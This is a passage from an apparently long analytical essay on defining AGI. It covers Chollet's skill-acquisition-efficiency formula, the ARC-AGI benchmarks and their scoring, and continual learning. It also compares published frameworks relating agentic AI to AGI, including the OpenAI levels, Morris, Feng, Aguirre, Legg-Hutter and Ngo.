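For each task $T$, the formula divides generalisation difficulty ($GD$) by the sum of prior knowledge ($P$) and experience ($E$). $C$ is a course of practice that brings the system to the required skill $\theta_T$, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability, so a system that learns the task only half the time gets half the credit. The weight $\omega_T$ reflects how much people value skill at the task.

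The definitions of $P$, $E$ and $GD$ measure information by the length of computer programs. $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$, and $H(s|x)$ is the length of the shortest one that does so with $x$ available. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does the task well enough, $Z$ the system before it starts practising, and $R$ the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. Then

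$$P = \frac{H(S)-H(S|Z)}{H(S)}, \qquad GD = \frac{H(S|R,Z)}{H(S)}$$

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system already contains before practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share found in neither the unpractised system nor the simplest strategy that worked during practice, even when the two are combined. If that strategy also works in the test, $GD$ is zero and the system gets no credit, because it never had to go beyond what it practised. Experience is the relevant information available at each step of practice that is not already in the system, added up over all steps and divided by $H(S)$.

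Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game and end up playing it equally well. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Both systems start with 200 of those bits, so $P$ is 0.2. The simplest strategy that won during practice lacks 500 of them, so $GD$ is 0.5. The fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time and gets the other 800 bits from practice, so its $E$ is 0.8. The slow learner has to see the same lessons repeatedly, and Chollet counts each lesson every time it appears until the system has absorbed it. Say this brings the slow learner's $E$ to 2.3.

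The table sets $\omega_T\theta_T$ to 1 and adds a pre-programmed system whose developers supplied 900 of the 1,000 bits. All three systems play equally well.

| System | $P$ | $E$ | $GD$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner scores lower because it needed more experience. The pre-programmed system has the same $P + E$ as the fast learner, but it started with only 100 bits missing, so its $GD$ can't be above 0.1.

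Someone who only wants a good card player should probably choose the pre-programmed system, which needs the least practice. So the formula doesn't measure usefulness, and it may not cover everything people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. These limits are a good reason for a definition of AGI to require both breadth and learning.

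### From a formula to a test

Nobody can calculate the formula directly. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for determining whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. Finding short programs can still give an upper estimate of $H$.

Prior knowledge is hard to measure even roughly. Chollet considers it generally impractical to quantify in full, and for a language model it would mean working out how much of a task's solution is already in the model's parameters. People also have to choose the tasks and their weights $\omega_T$, and different choices could rank the same two systems differently.

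Chollet's practical alternative to measuring prior knowledge and experience is to keep them roughly equal. All test-takers get the same few examples of tasks. The tasks rely only on knowledge everyone has, and they stay secret so that developers can't prepare for them. Differences in score should then mostly reflect differences in learning. The ARC-AGI tests follow this plan, though Chollet admits that the first one doesn't quantify the generalisation difficulty of its tasks.

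### Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few examples (3.3 on average) in which the same hidden rule turns an input grid into an output grid, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker gets a new input grid and must construct the output, with every cell correct, in at most three tries. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. They rely on what some psychologists call core knowledge, a set of assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry that people seem to be born with.

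At first, there was little evidence that people could solve the puzzles. Three people with high IQs tried them separately, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of the three. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that more than 400 untrained people helped calibrate ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format but need more steps of reasoning, and they take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the older ones.

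AI systems progressed slowly, then caught up quickly. In 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%, and a version of OpenAI's o3 model tuned for the puzzles set a record that December. The winners of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the results table ARC Prize published in November 2026.

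Developers may have "bought" some of this improvement in Chollet's sense. A company can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, and then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such puzzles, a private one may contain little that is new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and no mention of ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. This shows that the model had learned the format, but not how much that helped, since a model could pick up the colour code from a few web pages.

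### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are for testing companies' models, and 55, which are kept more secure, are for a competition. *Schema* (2026), a paper on AI agents that learn unknown environments, counts 183 levels in the public games.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things, and conventions such as green for "go".

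They also tried to make each game unlike the others. They treated two games as probably too similar if one program that could play both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. This is a rough but practical version of Chollet's comparison of program lengths.

To set the human baseline, ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and had ten of them attempt each of 414 candidate games. The designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten finished every level on first contact. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person would score 100%.

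The score depends on how many actions a system needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the extra credit for beating people. The baseline $h$ is the upper median among the people who finished the level, for example the third best of five. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15$, or 40%.

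The square is meant to discourage blind search. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best entries tried as many actions as possible, hoping to come across a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops an AI once it has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as negligible because such slow play would earn almost nothing anyway, but this leaves out the later levels, which the AI never gets to play. An AI that took six times as many actions as people to work out the first of five levels, and then matched them on the rest, would score about 94% without the limit and zero with it. The test may therefore fail to distinguish an AI that starts slowly from one that can't learn at all.

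*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the 2025 competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. Actions are a reasonable stand-in for $E$ in Chollet's formula, but the score doesn't count computation, which he treats as a separate kind of efficiency, so a system can compute for any length of time between moves. The score also doesn't account for prior knowledge, so the comparison depends on how well the designers made games that earlier training doesn't help with.

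ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one run of GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. Human participants were paid about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### Scores up to November 2026

At launch, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. These scores are comparable because they all come from ARC Prize's standard harness. Astra also scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this score and Sol's 7.8%, which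 many people compare, come from different harnesses.

Quite different behaviour can produce the same score. A system could get 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching people on 62.7% of the games and failing the others completely. The second is probably closer to the truth, because ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even in games it could finish. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from understanding more games rather than from using fewer actions.

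Scores in ARC Prize's November table are higher still: 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The table doesn't give the harness, and according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, results may come from either the standard harness or one with the provider's own features. The new scores therefore don't establish a rise from 62.7% in two months. Still, the test no longer separates the leading models, at least in their best set-ups.

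### Sessions, lasting skills and retraining

"Learning" can refer to several things that happen at different times and depend on different people:

- Learning within a session affects only the current job. A coding agent might notice that a project uses an odd naming convention, follow it all afternoon, and know nothing about it the next day.
- Persistent learning, or continual learning, carries over to later jobs without help from developers. The system might save notes for itself or update its own weights.
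- Learning by retraining happens when developers collect data and train a new version. The security team did this to make the flaw-finder.

Changing a system's weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning that persists across sessions. In test-time training, which produced the 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a system adjusts its weights while taking the test. If it discards the changes after each puzzle, it has learned only within a session. A system with fixed weights could learn persistently by keeping good notes.

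Automatic nightly training is harder to classify. It seems fair to call it persistent learning if the system trains itself on each day's work and nobody chooses the data or checks the result. If engineers have to prepare the data each time, it is retraining, however often they do it.

Even learning within a session requires some memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model could see what had happened but not why it had made each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the conversation, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Some of the low scores in mid-2026 were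 therefore partly due to the lost reasoning rather than an inability to work out the rules.

### Does AGI require continual learning?

Definitions of AGI differ in the kind of learning they require:

| Definition | Learning required |
|---|---|
| METR | None |
| OpenAI's charter | None stated, though many jobs depend on persistent learning |
| Morris and colleagues | New skills, with no rule about how long they must last |
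| Hendrycks and colleagues | Persistent, since storing long-term memories is one of the ten abilities |
| Chollet's formula | Within one task |
| ARC Prize | Any skill a person can acquire, as efficiently as a person |

Chollet's formula does not require continual learning, although people often cite him in support of it. To keep the formula simple, he assumes that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge and carries nothing over from the last one. A system that forgot everything between tasks could therefore get an excellent score. He says the formula could easily be extended to lifelong learning.

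Whether retraining counts as learning by the system depends on what "the system" includes. Chollet gives the example of a procedure that trains neural networks to play games. He treats the procedure as the intelligent system and the trained network as its product. By the same reasoning, the security team and its training software could count as a learner, with the old vulnerabilities as its experience. But if the level is assigned to the coding agent as its company released it, this retraining doesn't count as the agent's own learning.

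ARC Prize's definition seems to require persistent learning, because "any skill a human can" acquire includes surgery and Mandarin, which nobody learns in one sitting. Its ARC-AGI-3 games can't test this. Successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, and each person played a game only once. A system could get a perfect score without remembering anything from one game to the next.

A system could do without continual learning if it already knew nearly everything its work required, or if its sessions lasted for months. An AI tax adviser trained on every tax code wouldn't need to learn tax law on the job, but it would need to learn that one client always sends receipts late and another has a second business, which developers can't put into the training data beforehand. If saved notes are enough for this, they should count, so the working definition should require lasting skills but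 not any particular way of storing them.

Testing for this would be slow but simple. Evaluators could teach a system an unfamiliar procedure with as many examples as a new employee would get, end the session, and test it a week later without help from its developers. They would also have to repeat some older tests, because training a neural network on new material can make it worse at tasks it could already do.

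### Do the games measure a narrow skill?

One objection is that companies can train models to work out small puzzle games, as they can for any other skill. Keeping the games secret doesn't prevent this, because the format is public. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was known and suggests that targeted training could plausibly explain its high score, though there is no proof.

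Some evidence comes from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with two other models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have learned them from the game. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks these results fit training on data from the genre, but he can't tell from the benchmark what data Anthropic used, and results from a couple of games could be chance.

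Another version of the objection is that the games test perception. People see each frame as a picture, while a model may receive it as a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* rejects this on the grounds that Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers at Duke University gave it a special harness. But the harness let the model run code on the record of past frames, so it could have helped with perception as well as strategy. The result shows that the model could play the game with the right tools, but not what it lacked without them.

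Chollet originally replied that people who do well on intelligence tests like ARC tend to do well on all kinds of mental work. GPT-5's uneven abilities showed that such patterns in people needn't hold for machines. In 2019, Chollet called his claims highly speculative and compared them to an earlier researcher's hope that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities. He also said that one of ARC's weaknesses was the lack of evidence that its scores predict anything else.

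*ARC-AGI-3* argues more convincingly that ARC-AGI-1 had a good record of predicting progress. Scores on that test stayed low for years while models got bigger, then rose when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. Coding agents became widely useful soon afterwards. This is only one successful prediction, but benchmarks that models were already passing by memorisation would have been less likely to reveal the change.

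The November results support the sceptics in one respect. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, and a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. If a general ability to learn explained the puzzle scores, it ought to help more with the games, which the same organisation designed around the same kind of prior knowledge. An unsuitable harness could explain part of the gap, as it did for Sol. But since success at the puzzles doesn't transfer to the games, there is little reason to assume that success at the games transfers to office work.

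ARC Prize says that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra's score doesn't make it AGI. A high score is therefore evidence that a system learns efficiently in one kind of simple environment. That evidence is useful, since no leading model could do this in March 2026, but it isn't enough to establish whether a system meets the learning condition for AGI.

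Chollet's 2019 paper proposed a broader test, which takes an AI trained on one video game and measures how much practice it needs to learn related games that its developers don't know about. The same approach would work for jobs. An evaluator could invent a programming language, give coding agents and human programmers the manual and a few worked examples, and count how many more examples each needs before writing the language as well as an experienced user.

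### How much do people already know?

Another objection is that people also rely on a lot of prior knowledge, so it's unfair to praise them for learning from little. An adult who tries ARC-AGI-3 for the first time has spent decades watching objects move and getting machines to work.

Chollet agrees that people don't start from nothing. He says our ability to learn quickly comes from innate assumptions, because it's impossible to learn from data without assuming something about it. He therefore proposes building tests around the assumptions that everyone shares. He thinks there can't be many, since evolution passes on information slowly and only about features of the world that stay stable for a long time.

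This handles innate knowledge better than knowledge people acquire later. The ARC-AGI-3 games have levels and an undo button, and at least one gives the player three lives. The designers excluded cultural symbols, but these game features are also conventions, familiar to anyone who grew up with video games. It would be useful to know how people who have never played video games perform compared with those who have. Chollet concedes that ARC may not capture innate knowledge correctly, and that researchers still don't know exactly what such knowledge includes.

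Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but this alone doesn't show that they learn a particular task inefficiently, because Chollet's formula counts only knowledge relevant to that task. Training on every tax code, for example, gives a model hardly any advantage in a game about sliding coloured blocks. A larger volume of training data does, however, make it much more likely that some of it is relevant.

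Assigning a capability level may not require a full accounting of prior knowledge. An employer who wants to know whether a graduate learns quickly doesn't adjust for 16 years of schooling. If a system and a good new employee face tasks that are new to both, and the system needs no more examples to learn them, it has the ability the definition is meant to capture, regardless of its training data.

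It is hard to show that the tasks are new to the system. Companies seldom publish their training data, and a model may have trained on millions of similar tasks without having seen the exact one in the test. The safest approach is to write the tasks after the company has finished training the model, and to make them unlike anything in earlier tests. Evaluators would then need new tasks for every generation of models.

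## How agentic AI and AGI relate in published frameworks

The working definition of AGI requires expert-level breadth and efficient learning but doesn't mention acting, while the working definition of agentic AI requires sustained action but doesn't mention breadth. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

Published frameworks disagree about how agentic AI and AGI relate, and two extreme cases show where. A driverless taxi drives all day without help but can do nothing else. The second case is a hypothetical oracle that answers questions at expert level in nearly every field but never takes an action, not even running a search.

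### Agents as a step on a ladder

In July 2024, OpenAI told its employees about a five-level scale for tracking progress towards AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes the levels:

1. Chatbots that hold a conversation
2. "Reasoners" that do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools
3. Agents that can take actions
4. AI that helps with inventions
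5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation

At the time, the company reportedly placed itself at level 1 and close to level 2.

Ranking systems on a single ladder implies that they all gain their abilities in the same order. The taxi doesn't fit, because it takes actions, as level 3 requires, but can't hold a conversation or solve a chemistry problem. OpenAI made the scale for its own general-purpose systems, though, so this isn't a serious objection. The oracle is a bigger problem. It can't get past level 2 without acting, but if a chemist asks it for a better catalyst and the answer works, it has helped with an invention, which is the condition for level 4.

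The scale doesn't define where AGI begins. Goldman asks whether it is level 4, level 5 or some later level, and notes that the answer had commercial consequences, because OpenAI's board decides when the company has reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems", so AGI can't come below level 3, the level for agents. Being an agent is therefore necessary for AGI on this scale, but probably not sufficient.

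### Autonomy as a separate axis

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance and generality, using six levels that describe the AI's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, has five levels, which describe the user's role.

| Level | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: a person does everything | No such level |
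| 1 | Tool: automates small parts of a task the person controls | Operator: plans and decides, with help on request |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when asked | Collaborator: shares the planning and work, and can take over |
| 3 | Collaborator: works with the person as an equal | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent leads |
| 4 | Expert: leads, while the person guides it or does subtasks | Approver: resolves problems and signs off important actions |
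| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Observer: can only watch, or switch the agent off |

The same number or word can mean different things on the two scales. The "consultant" is the AI on Morris and colleagues' scale and the user on Feng and colleagues' scale. At level 5, Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous AI to consult people when appropriate, whereas Feng and colleagues' agent has no way of taking users' advice. An assistant that works alone for weeks but asks before signing a contract could therefore be at level 5 on the first scale and level 4 on the second.

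Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency because it can do very little, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

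In Morris and colleagues' scheme, an oracle AI could be an Expert AGI that people use as a Consultant, provided it can also learn new skills, as they require. They say explicitly that someone might develop an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously.

Morris and colleagues say a car that can drive itself anywhere would probably be an Exceptional or Superhuman Narrow AI. Such a car seems fully autonomous, but they predict the top autonomy level will probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and they list no narrow system that could reach it. Their only example at that level is a personal assistant, so they may be thinking of one that handles whatever its user needs. If so, their autonomy axis partly measures generality.

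Morris and colleagues also connect the axes by saying that capability "unlocks" autonomy levels without determining which one people choose. They add that the upper levels may only work well if the AI can ask for help at the right times, an ability they also consider a prerequisite for generality. In their scheme, the autonomy an AI is permitted is therefore separate from its capability, but the skill of using that autonomy well is part of capability.

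The test for autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose does not fully separate autonomy from capability. In this test, called "assisted evaluation", the agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a user helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches the threshold, and the help it needed determines its level.

Suppose one coding agent can't fix a difficult bug without advice, while another could fix it alone but asks for advice at each stage because its developer designed it to. Both might be rated level 3, though only the second agent's level reflects a design choice. A framework that defines autonomy as permission should therefore record what the developer allows, and use the assisted test to measure how much help the system needs.

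A test that allows no human help can miss a risky agent. Feng and colleagues describe one agent that can earn money by itself and another that needs a user to approve a step. Only the first would pass such a test, but if approval takes one click, the two are about equally risky.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agentic profiles reverse the usual arrangement by treating generality as one of four properties of an agent. According to *Defining AI Agents*, they criticise Morris and colleagues for offering only "narrow" and "general", and instead use five levels of generality, the highest being a fully general system that can do every human cognitive task. The profiles help classify systems such as a coding agent that can also plan a holiday, but the oracle is a borderline case because it barely counts as an agent.

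### AGI as an overlap of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines full AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. This excludes a self-driving taxi, which isn't general, and an oracle that lacks autonomy.

Aguirre wants to use the scheme to set legal liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they weren't at fault. Systems that clearly lack one of the properties could get a "safe harbor" from strict liability. His examples include self-driving cars and a highly capable general system that is "passive", much like the oracle.

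A liability rule can reasonably consider autonomy, because a system that acts unsupervised can do damage before anyone notices. But including autonomy in a capability scale would count permission as skill, as with the flaw-finder. For example, the Keep the Future Human website defines "weak" AGI as performing tasks at an average human level, "partial" AGI as performing most tasks at expert level with "significant but limited autonomy", and "full" AGI as working autonomously. The oracle is too skilled for the first definition and not autonomous enough for the other two.

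Aguirre also concedes that the three properties are hard to separate, because a large increase in one tends to increase the others. It may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with deliberately weak planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Otherwise, someone might turn a passive system into an agent just by connecting it to a harness, and the safe harbor would cover a system that a single software update could turn into full AGI.

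Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, quantifies a similar idea with a scale that runs from fixed automation, such as the invoice workflow, to full AGI and beyond. He scores systems on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning and memory, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean. A zero on any axis makes the total zero, so an oracle with no autonomy would score zero regardless of its other abilities. With equal weights and perfect scores on the other nine axes, raising its autonomy from 0 to 0.01 would raise its total from 0 to 0.63.

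Chojecki's measure of autonomy is also odd. It is the average number of actions an agent takes without interruption, divided by a cap and then rescaled. If the cap is 100, an agent that fixes every bug in 10 actions gets 0.1 before rescaling, while one that takes 100 aimless actions gets 1. Chojecki also recommends reporting the share of tasks that agents finish without human intervention, which would be a better basis for the score.

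He presents the scale as a complement to Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Their tests describe a system's cognitive abilities, while his are meant to show what it can reliably do in open-ended settings. He would require a minimum score on the cognitive tests before people delegated work to a system. Using the two approaches together this way seems better than defining AGI by either one alone.

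### Intelligence as achieving goals

A more radical approach makes acting part of the meaning of intelligence. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, developed it with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed about 70 informal definitions and concluded that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this is

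$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing actions, as it was for the coding agent. Each $\mu$ is now an environment rather than the earlier memory rule, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce. An environment's rewards define the goal, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, the same kind of quantity as Chollet's $H$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

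Suppose there were only three environments, described by programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets full reward in the 10-bit environment and none elsewhere scores about 0.001. A generalist that gets half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and none in the third scores about 0.19. The taxi is like the specialist, because city traffic takes a very long program to describe and mastering it therefore adds almost nothing to the score.

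Legg and Hutter include goals because, as *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* argues, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences if the agent had no objective. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that the underlying theory extends earlier work on prediction to agents that act rather than only think about what they observe.

The oracle's score depends on how people connect it to its environments. Text counts as an action in this framework, so the oracle gets full credit in environments where a single answer is enough. If it stops after that answer, it scores little more in environments that require a sequence of moves. But if a harness repeatedly prompts it for the next move and carries out each answer, the same oracle might do very well. The formula therefore can't separate broad knowledge from the ability to act on it, which is a limitation when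 we need to know which of the two a system lacks.

It isn't a practical test either, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the definition as theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use the measure to ground their discussion of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, though they say they don't apply it literally. They point out that it properly applies to a learning algorithm over its whole lifetime, so the right comparison for a language model would be its training method, not the trained model. Their working definition of AGI is Morris and colleagues' Competent level, which doesn't mention agency,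 even though Legg and Hutter built goals into their own definition of intelligence.

### Longer tasks and a category in between

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing a single AGI threshold with a scale based on time. A system is a $t$-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each task. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams, write short articles and learn the rules of new games. A one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects and carry out plans such as founding a company. A one-year AGI would have to be better than experts at nearly everything.

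Both $t$ and METR's time horizon refer to human working time, but METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks. A system with an eight-hour horizon on that suite could still be very poor at law or history, and so not qualify as even a one-minute AGI.

Ngo's definition doesn't mention agency, but a system needs more of it as $t$ grows. Nobody can act, observe the result and revise a plan several times in one second, so a very short task can't test the agent loop. The oracle might therefore be a one-hour AGI, but it couldn't found a company, because that depends on what customers and investors do along the way. The taxi isn't a t-AGI for any $t$, because it lacks breadth.

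Task length is an imperfect guide to agency. A proof that takes a mathematician a month may need no outside information, while a ten-minute phone call to calm an angry customer requires constant adjustment. A framework based on $t$ should report results separately for long tasks that depend on feedback, since a system could do well on average by writing excellent proofs and reports.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial capable intelligence" as a category between the chatbots of 2023 and AGI. Morris and colleagues summarise it as AI with enough performance and generality to complete complex, multi-step tasks in the open world. Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" gives an AI \$100,000 and several months to turn it into \$1 million.

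The oracle fails this test by design, because it can't buy or sell anything. The taxi could pass only if its fares were very high. A trading program might pass without being able to do anything else, so passing is better evidence of agency than of breadth. A single success isn't strong evidence of skill either, because a gambler who makes fair bets until reaching \$1 million or losing everything has a one in ten chance of succeeding. Morris and colleagues worry that a pure profit target could encourage harmful behaviour, but they like the emphasis on complex tasks that people value. They think their Competent level fits Suleyman's idea, which suggests that his in-between category overlaps with what many people call AGI.

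### Can there be AGI without agency?

"Agency" can refer to what a system is able to do or to what people let it do. An AGI could lack agency in the second sense. Just as a surgeon suspended by a hospital is still a surgeon, a system could still be an AGI if the company that built it let it do nothing but answer questions.

The idea of AGI without the ability to act is more controversial. One argument for it is that a lot of expert work consists of producing an answer, such as a legal opinion, a diagnosis from a scan or a translation. Aguirre takes the possibility of a passive but highly capable general system seriously enough to write a legal exemption for it. Under a definition that requires competence in only "most" cognitive domains, a system could also qualify despite failing in a few that mainly involve acting, such as negotiation.

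Nearly every profession has long projects in which later steps depend on facts that nobody has at the start. The oracle could write a superb opening brief for a lawsuit, but if three months later a witness changes her story and the other side makes an offer, no answer from the first day could have dealt with both. To win the case, someone has to bring each development back to the oracle and ask what to do next.

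If the person working with the oracle is a good lawyer who decides which developments matter and which advice to take, then the two of them did the work together, and we haven't learned whether the oracle could conduct a lawsuit itself. If the person only relays messages and follows instructions, the oracle is choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones, which makes it an agent with the person as a slow and expensive harness. Neither case shows that a system can do long expert work without agency.

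A good oracle still might not be a good agent. Its individual answers could be excellent while its strategy drifted over the months, because small errors accumulated or it didn't retain its reason for rejecting the first offer. That is a reason to test performance on long projects directly instead of inferring it from exams.

The learning half of the working definition is also a reason to expect AGI to be agentic. In ARC-AGI-3's games, unlike the earlier grid puzzles, the player has to act before there is anything to study. Many human skills, such as interviewing and debugging, are similar, and a system that can't try things could learn them only from other people's records.

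The working definition of AGI should include the ability to act, at least if "expert-level" covers each field's long projects as well as its exam questions. It shouldn't include permission to act. Agentic AI doesn't require AGI, as the coding agent shows. Raters should therefore test a system on long tasks with a suitable harness before giving it an AGI level, and record separately how much freedom its users allow it. If they test only the restricted form its company sells, they could underestimate what it would do with a few more tools.

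### How the frameworks compare

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a useful standard for comparing definitions. A definition must specify whether it requires, excludes or grades autonomy, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a good answer to a prompt counts. The paper gives OpenAI's charter only partial credit, on the grounds that its reference to replacing a worker implies a position on autonomy without stating it. That seems harsh, since the charter's definition begins with "highly autonomous", but the paper's criterion concerns systems that set their own goals, which the charter doesn't address.

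In the table, "agency" includes autonomy. For the cognitive tests of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Burnell and colleagues, the table shows only whether autonomy is one of the abilities scored. Most of the verdicts on the taxi and the oracle come from applying the definitions, not from published ratings.

| Framework | Is agency part of it? | Driverless taxi | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels | Required from level 3; AGI has no stated level | No clear place | Level 2, or 4 if its answers lead to inventions |
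| OpenAI's charter | Required | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Morris and colleagues | Graded, separately from AGI | Exceptional or Superhuman Narrow AI | Could be AGI, used as a Consultant |
| Feng and colleagues | Graded; AGI not defined | User is an approver or observer | User is an operator, if it counts as an agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Graded, with generality as one dimension | High autonomy, low generality | High generality, low autonomy |
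| Aguirre | Required for full AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Chojecki | Required and graded | Low, for lack of generality | Zero if it has no autonomy |
| Legg and Hutter | Required by the definition of intelligence | Close to zero | Depends on the harness |
| Genewein and colleagues | Unstated in their definition of AGI | Not AGI | Could be AGI |
| Ngo's t-AGI | Unstated, but many long tasks need it | Not a t-AGI | Could be one for short tasks |
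| Suleyman's artificial capable intelligence | Required | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| METR's definition of AGI | Unstated, but months-long projects need it | Not AGI | Probably not AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not one of the ten abilities | Very low score | Could score highly |
| Burnell and colleagues | Not one of the ten faculties, though planning is included | Very uneven profile | Could have a strong profile |

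## What task-specific tuning changes

The security team built the flaw-finder by changing the coding agent's training, tools, instructions and harness all at once. If the flaw-finder detects twice as many flaws, the total doesn't show which change helped. The changes also differ in cost and in how they affect the system's other abilities.

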